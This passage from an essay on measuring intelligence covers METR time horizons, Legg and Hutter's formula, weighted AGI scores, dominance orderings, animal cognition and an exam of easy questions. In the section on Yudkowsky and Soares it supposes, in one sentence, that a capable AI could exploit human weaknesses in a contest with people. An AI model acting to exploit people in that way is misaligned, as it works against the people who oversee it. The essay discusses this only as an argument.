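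On the original tasks, the best systems' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. GPT-4 (2023) has a horizon of about four minutes. Lewis gives 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes, or about 12 hours, for its successor, Opus 4.6. The last system on METR's plot is Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026 with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

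METR also warned in May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends the trend into the future, therefore leaves out every system above that limit. A system with a 50 per cent horizon of 20 hours fails mainly on tasks longer than 20 hours, and the set has very few of those, so its horizon depends on a handful of results and on the shape of the fitted curve. In an example from Lewis, changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its horizon by about 25 per cent, because the curve becomes steeper and crosses 50 per cent earlier.

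The curve also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the shape of the relationship from data on 26 systems. They found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. A system that goes from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. The new curve predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's type of curve did, mostly for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, but it made little difference for the strongest systems.

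They also found that when METR ran a system repeatedly on the same task, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of cases. If success depended only on human time, the figure would be about 60 per cent. A 50 per cent horizon of two hours therefore seems to mean that a system reliably does about half of the two-hour tasks and reliably fails at the rest, but human time doesn't show which tasks it will do.

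A task also has no fixed length, since the time depends on who does it. Lewis cites a METR comparison in which METR's own engineers did jobs on its code about ten times faster than the outsiders it had hired. Using the faster times throughout would divide every horizon by ten. At one doubling every seven months, AI would reach any given horizon about 23 months later. The trend is less affected than the individual values, because the order of the systems and the doubling time would stay the same as long as the experts were ten times faster on short and long tasks alike.

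Exponential growth in horizons doesn't show that ability is growing exponentially. Opus 4.6's horizon is 426 minutes longer than Opus 4.5's, a gain larger than Opus 4.5's whole horizon. Lewis notes that if minutes measured ability, this one new version would be a greater advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. He thinks that the time a task takes people grows exponentially with its difficulty. If so, the logarithm of the horizon is a better measure of ability, and progress looks much closer to a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian's work gives this some support. When they estimated ability directly, without converting it to human time, their estimates almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons.

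Whether the time a task takes people is a good measure of its difficulty also depends on the field. That time predicts AI success well for METR's software tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR found only a weak link between the two for questions about videos, and a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of paid work.

Time horizons could also rank people, if they all attempted the tasks under the same conditions. Lewis mentions a time horizon of about 1.5 hours for the people METR timed, who often failed or gave up on longer tasks. Among trained programmers, the ranking would probably correlate somewhat with IQ, since ability tests predict how well people do complex work. In the whole population, it would mostly show who can program. A brilliant historian who had never written code would score below a mediocre software engineer, and far below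 GPT-5.

### Every environment a computer could run

Any list of tasks favours somebody, as a list of software tasks favours programmers. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that researchers should stop trying to measure intelligence and instead measure a system's average performance across a whole distribution of tasks. But a system that fails at trivial tasks can have the same average as one that fails only at the hardest, so they also measure how tightly a system's successes are bunched along the scale of difficulty. The tighter the bunching, the more general they consider the system.

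This second number can't rank systems by itself. Under the formula, a system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has a generality of 3.5. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 2 can do all of that and more, but it gets only 1.2 because its successes are more spread out. The average avoids this problem, but someone still has to decide which tasks to include in the distribution and how much each should count.

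Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed an answer in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They had collected some 70 definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, which Dhar and colleagues quote: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula includes every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent being measured, π, could be a person, an animal or a program. An environment, μ, is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze, a game of chess or a stock market. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and Legg and Hutter limit it to between 0 and 1. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The sum covers all the environments, so an agent scores highly by doing well in many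 of them.

The factor 2^(−K) gives simpler environments more weight, halving the weight with each additional bit of program length. An environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. This weighting keeps the infinite sum finite and follows Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more credence. An agent that always tries the simplest pattern consistent with what it has seen will tend to do well.

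Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Proving that a 500-bit program is the shortest for some environment would require ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time without finishing, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. Researchers can only approximate the measure, for instance by testing an agent in a random sample of environments with short programs.

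A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in or, in the theory, on the reference machine that runs it. Suppose environment A has a 3-bit program on one machine and environment B a 6-bit program. One agent earns 0.9 in A and 0.2 in B, and a second earns the reverse. Counting only these two environments, the first agent wins by 0.116 to 0.039. On another machine, where A needs 6 bits and B needs 3, the second agent wins by the same margin.

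By a well-known theorem, switching machines can change the complexity of every environment by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. This still allows large differences, since 20 bits are enough to change a weight by a factor of a million. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed that for any agent a computer can run, there is a reference machine on which the agent scores almost the maximum. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". Allowing only simple machines would exclude the most contrived cases, but this requires a definition of "simple" that doesn't itself depend on the choice of machine.

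The formula applies to people unchanged, so in principle it can rank them, but there is little reason to expect the ranking to match IQ. It gives much of its weight to environments so simple that nearly everyone would soon do equally well in them. Vocabulary and general knowledge raise IQ scores, but they would help only in environments far too complex to carry much weight. In 2011, Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, gave a test based on similar ideas to 20 people and to Q-learning, a simple program that learns by trial and error. The program did about as well as the people, although it could do almost nothing else that they could.

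## Whether minds can be put in a single order

Any ranking of minds by what they can do depends on which tasks are included and how much weight each gets, and even Legg and Hutter's formula leaves part of that choice to whoever applies it. Some philosophers conclude that no set of tasks and weights is correct, and therefore that minds have no single order from less to more intelligent.

### The case against a single line

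*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. There are a huge number of types of goals and environments, and a mind can do well with some and badly with others. To measure intelligence with one number, a researcher would have to sort tasks into types, decide how much each type counts and choose a formula for combining the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that every such choice is arbitrary. If one set of choices gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give it a very different number.

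They don't accept human ability as a neutral standard either. Apes presumably have general intelligence although they can't spell, and people can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. The human standard is also vague. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company NVIDIA, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people in all areas) had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same about GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a test.

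Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes chatbots as "savant systems", which surpass people in some ways and fall far short in others. A chatbot would have to get worse at what it does best to match a normal human on ordinary tasks. Schneider warns that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superhuman may be unprepared for what happens.

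Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this kind of mind "strange intelligence" and expect AI to remain strange. It has a different architecture from ours, evolution did not shape it, and its goals come from its makers. Even within one field, it may combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make. A single result is therefore weak evidence of a system's overall ability. An image-recognition program that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle has a blind spot, but so do people, who fall for optical illusions. Likewise, a high score on an IQ test does not prove broad ability.

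Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is weak where it cites the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in people. A century of test results shows a positive manifold, meaning that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. This affects how much the weights matter. Suppose ten abilities all correlate at 0.5. The average of any five then correlates at 0.83 with the average of the other five, so two psychologists whose tests had nothing in common would still rank people in a similar order. If the abilities were unrelated, the two averages would be unrelated too. Arbitrary weights are therefore a minor problem when comparing people with one another, but a serious one when comparing people with machines, whose strengths do not correlate in the same way.

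### Ten abilities at 10 per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems on a weighted list of abilities. It defines AGI as AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities and has ten entries worth 10 points each, so a system that reaches the adult's level on all of them scores 100 per cent. Most entries are divided into narrower abilities with their own points. Mathematics, for example, has 2 points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus.

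The definition describes tasks and gives examples rather than fixing a set of questions. Anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
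| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories, such as those of a conversation from the day before. It lost 4 of the 10 points for retrieval because it often made things up. Hendrycks and colleagues add that developers hide such gaps by using one ability to compensate for another. For instance, a model that can take in a very long text can reread its notes instead of remembering.

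There seem to be no official scores for models newer than GPT-5. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the November 2026 paper *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the published table. Newer models do far better than GPT-5 on unfamiliar puzzles such as the ARC tests, so GPT-5's profile is probably a poor guide to them.

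We can use the profile to check how much the weights matter. Suppose that storing memories counts for 30 per cent, because a mind that can't learn from experience is badly limited, and the other nine abilities share the rest equally. GPT-5's score then falls from 57 to 44. If general knowledge, literacy and mathematics count for 20 per cent each, because schools emphasise them most, the score rises to 74. Neither set of weights is absurd. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weights because a system with 90 per cent for speed and nothing for memory storage would still get 9 points for speed.

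The list of abilities is also a choice. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities, including touch and smell, from a standard list of 16 because they wanted to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model but gives half of the total weight to sensorimotor ability, on the grounds that human thinking depends on having a body. A system that averaged 57 on the cognitive half and zero on the sensorimotor half would score 28.5 overall. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that psychology fixes the structure of abilities, but that whoever builds the score chooses the weights and the formula.

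Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their weighting is one of many possible, warn that the total score could mislead, and recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

### Penalizing imbalance

An average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, whatever the weights. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate competence in everything essential, just as the weakest part of an engine limits its power. His formula replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

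M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores on the ten abilities, and p determines how far a strength can offset a weakness. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at p = −1 the harmonic mean, both of which penalize low scores. For two abilities scored 90 and 10, the three means are 50, 30 and 18. Fourati's final score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

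| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

(Fourati gives GPT-5 an average of 58, one point above the current figure.)

The final score depends heavily on differences too small for any grader to measure. A zero would reduce the geometric and harmonic means to zero, so Fourati replaces it with about a millionth of the full score. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories. If it had scored 1 per cent, its ordinary average would have risen by only a tenth of a point, but Fourati's score would have risen from 24 to about 36.

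Fourati finds support in ARC-AGI-2, the test with coloured grids, where the strongest version of GPT-5 scored about 18 per cent, closer to 24 than to the ordinary average of 58. But its score on an easier set of grids could have matched the ordinary average. Fourati accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

Which formula is better depends on what one wants to predict. In 1953 surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, an American with severe epilepsy, and he could no longer form new lasting memories of facts and events. Two years later his IQ was 112. Someone who could not store new memories but got full marks for everything else would score 90 per cent on the ordinary average and about 38 per cent on Fourati's formula. The average is the better guide to how well this person would solve a puzzle in the next ten minutes, but Fourati's formula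 may better reflect whether they could hold down a job or live alone, since Molaison needed care for the rest of his life.

### What can be ordered without weights

Even if every set of weights is arbitrary, some comparisons come out the same under all of them. The table below gives made-up scores for three systems on three abilities. The last column weights reasoning at 70 per cent and the other two abilities at 15 per cent each.

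| System | Reasoning | Vision | Memory | Equal weights | Mostly reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 30 | 53.3 | 68.0 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 70 | 60.0 | 54.5 |
| C | 85 | 65 | 75 | 75.0 | 80.5 |

B beats A with equal weights and loses to A when reasoning counts most. C beats both with any weights because it has the highest score on each ability. Mathematicians say that C dominates A and B. One system dominates another if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. Ranking systems by dominance gives a partial order, in which some pairs have a definite ranking and others, like A and B, have none.

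Dominance also avoids the problem of units. Someone could stretch the memory scale so that the step from 70 to 75 became ten times as large as the step from 30 to 35. The averages would change, but C would still be ahead on memory.

GPT-5 dominates GPT-4, since it is at least as good on all ten abilities and on each of the 47 narrower ones that Hendrycks and colleagues graded. No choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead, so people can call GPT-5 an advance without settling what intelligence is. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument allows for such cases. They say, for example, that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

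Two people or models have a definite ranking if one is better at every ability, which happens more often when abilities correlate more strongly. If ten abilities were unrelated and followed the normal curve, one member would be better at all ten in 1 of 512 random pairs. With correlations of 0.5, typical of human mental tests, the share would be 18 per cent. With 0.73, the average that Ilić and Gignac found among language models, it would be about 38 per cent. So two people chosen at random usually have no definite ranking across ten abilities. An IQ score still ranks them by averaging over their differences, which is useful for prediction but adds a ranking that the partial order does not contain.

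The well-educated adult, with 10 points for every ability, also appears to dominate GPT-5, but only because the scoring has a ceiling. GPT-5 can write a page in a fraction of the time a person needs, yet it gets the same single point for writing speed as a system that only just keeps up with a person. It scores only 3 for speed overall because it failed the other tests, such as those of reaction time and moving a mouse pointer. Without the ceiling, GPT-5 would be ahead of the adult on some abilities and behind on others, so neither would dominate.

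Comparing two systems on more abilities can only remove their ranking or leave it unchanged, unless they had been exactly equal. The more finely a researcher divides the tasks, the more likely the weaker system is to do better on at least one, as Astra's predecessor did at presenting results in long office tasks.

### The precedent of other animals

Biologists have long tried to compare minds as different as a bird's and an ape's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel take this work as a reason for caution, because many species are very good at the few things they need to survive and poor at much else.

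Animals within one species show something like a general factor, but it seems to be weaker than in people. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, such as finding a hidden platform in water, and one factor explained 38 per cent of the differences. In 2020 Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues pooled 555 correlations between cognitive abilities in many species and found an average of 0.185. In a set of ten tests, that average would mean that the first component explained 27 per cent of the variance, compared with 55 per cent if the average were 0.5. Animal tests are often short and noisy, which lowers correlations, so the true average correlation may be higher.

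Abilities can also correlate across species. Simon Reader and colleagues (2011) counted published reports of tool use, innovation, social learning, deception and getting hard-to-reach foods in 62 primate species, and adjusted for how much each species had been studied. One factor explained about 65 per cent of the variance in these measures. This is fairly good evidence that primates have a rough overall order. But the reports come from people watching for behaviour that strikes them as clever, and all the species are close relatives with similar brains.

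The order can change when the tasks are less similar. Deborah Olson and colleagues (1995) tested memory in four related bird species. Clark's nutcracker, which buries thousands of seeds and finds them months later, did best at remembering locations but not at remembering colours. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) found that chimpanzees and children aged two and a half did about equally well on problems of space, quantity and cause, but the children solved about twice as many social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone else.

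The best-known claim that an animal surpasses people at a mental task comes from an experiment in Japan by Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa (2007). They showed participants five numerals scattered over a screen, then covered each one with a white square. Participants had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals beneath them. When the numerals were visible for only about a fifth of a second, a young chimpanzee named Ayumu was right about 80 per cent of the time and university students about 40 per cent. Many people took this as proof that chimpanzees have a better memory for images than humans do.

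But Ayumu had practised far more than the students had. His mother, who had also worked with numerals for years, did no better than the students. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people extended practice, and they became about as accurate as Ayumu. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson found much the same in 2010. So the experiment shows an ape keeping up with practised humans on one task, not that chimpanzees have a better memory than people. Even this result would be unexpected if the two species were far apart on a single scale.

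### Outdoing another kind of mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose diagram put the village idiot next to Einstein, and the AI researcher Nate Soares accept that intelligence is more than one quantity. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they say their warning about superintelligence doesn't depend on a single scale. They argue that an AI could have weaknesses and still far surpass people. Humans vastly outdo chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity, and people reached the Moon despite the many limitations of human thinking.

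This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the lack of a single scale rules out superintelligence. The reply doesn't require dominance, since chimpanzees keep some advantages, such as climbing. Humans control the chimpanzees' habitat because they are far better at the things that decide such a contest, including language, planning and building on what earlier generations learned. A purpose can therefore supply weights for different abilities. These weights aren't neutral, but they aren't arbitrary, because the outcome of the contest shows which abilities counted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is about intelligence in general, so it doesn't rule out ranking minds for a particular purpose.

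The comparison shows that such a gap is possible, but not that AI will open one. But unlike chimpanzees, who can't study human blind spots and exploit them, people can do this to machines. For example, researchers have altered pictures in ways no person would notice and reliably caused image-recognition programs to mislabel them. An AI with broad advantages might therefore be easier to defeat than its average ability suggests if someone found the right weakness, though a capable AI could also find and repair its weaknesses, or exploit ours.

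Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that there is a single scale, and they also think people will probably continue to outperform machines at some things for as long as the two have different architectures. A different architecture is a reason to expect different mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee that people will stay ahead at anything. Chess programs, which work very differently from human players, still misjudge some blocked positions called fortresses, and may rate a position as winning when a strong human player can see it's a draw. But people still lose to the programs, so an advantage of this kind can be too small to change who wins. We would need evidence to know whether people will keep any larger advantage.

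### Failing the easy questions

Some of the most recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026. It collects elementary questions that leading models sometimes get wrong. One picture shows several coffee mugs, and the model has to count the ones in the foreground that aren't steaming. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

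Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts in 20 categories. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and measured whether each could solve a task at all and whether it did so consistently across repeated attempts and closely related versions.

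| Measure | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Correct on a single attempt | 96% to 98% |
| Families solved at least once in several attempts | 100% |
| Families solved consistently | 80.5% to 92.4% (average 85.8%) |

Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the best model. The others varied widely, and one solved only 18.6 per cent of the families consistently. About 73 per cent of all wrong answers were in visual perception, where more reasoning time helped much less than it did with text and symbols.

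These results support the idea that AI is strange. Kelly and colleagues mention a reported computer-checked proof related to one of the most famous problems in mathematics, yet models of the same generation can miscount mugs. The best models solved every family at least once, so they have the abilities in question but use them unreliably. Some unreliability is unavoidable at this level of accuracy. If each attempt has a 97 per cent chance of success, four independent attempts will all succeed only 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴), as would those of a person who slipped on three questions in a hundred. The designers aimed for tasks that a majority of people can complete, so a score below 100 per cent is not necessarily below the human level.

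For the argument with Yudkowsky and Soares, the size of the weakness matters less than whether it limits what a model can do. A job with 20 elementary steps, each with a 97 per cent chance of success, would be completed without a mistake only 54 per cent of the time. A model that noticed its mistakes and tried again would do much better, since it is nearly always able to do each step. Making 3 errors in 100 at reading neon signs would hardly hold back a system that worked entirely in text.

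The exam can't show how common such failures are. Kelly and colleagues started from model mistakes that people had shared on social media. They kept a new question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and only if the failure would look absurd to people. The reverse method could collect questions that models always get right and most people get wrong, such as multiplying two six-digit numbers without paper. That collection would make people look defective, just as this one does models.

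The way the designers chose questions also makes it hard to tell whether the strangeness is fading. Developers will probably train the next models to count mugs and read signs, and scores will rise. But a new exam built the same way would again consist of questions that the models of the time got wrong. Better evidence would be how hard it is to find such questions. If people found it harder each year to think of a simple question that the best models fail, AI would be coming closer to dominating people on such tasks, and the choice of weights would matter less.
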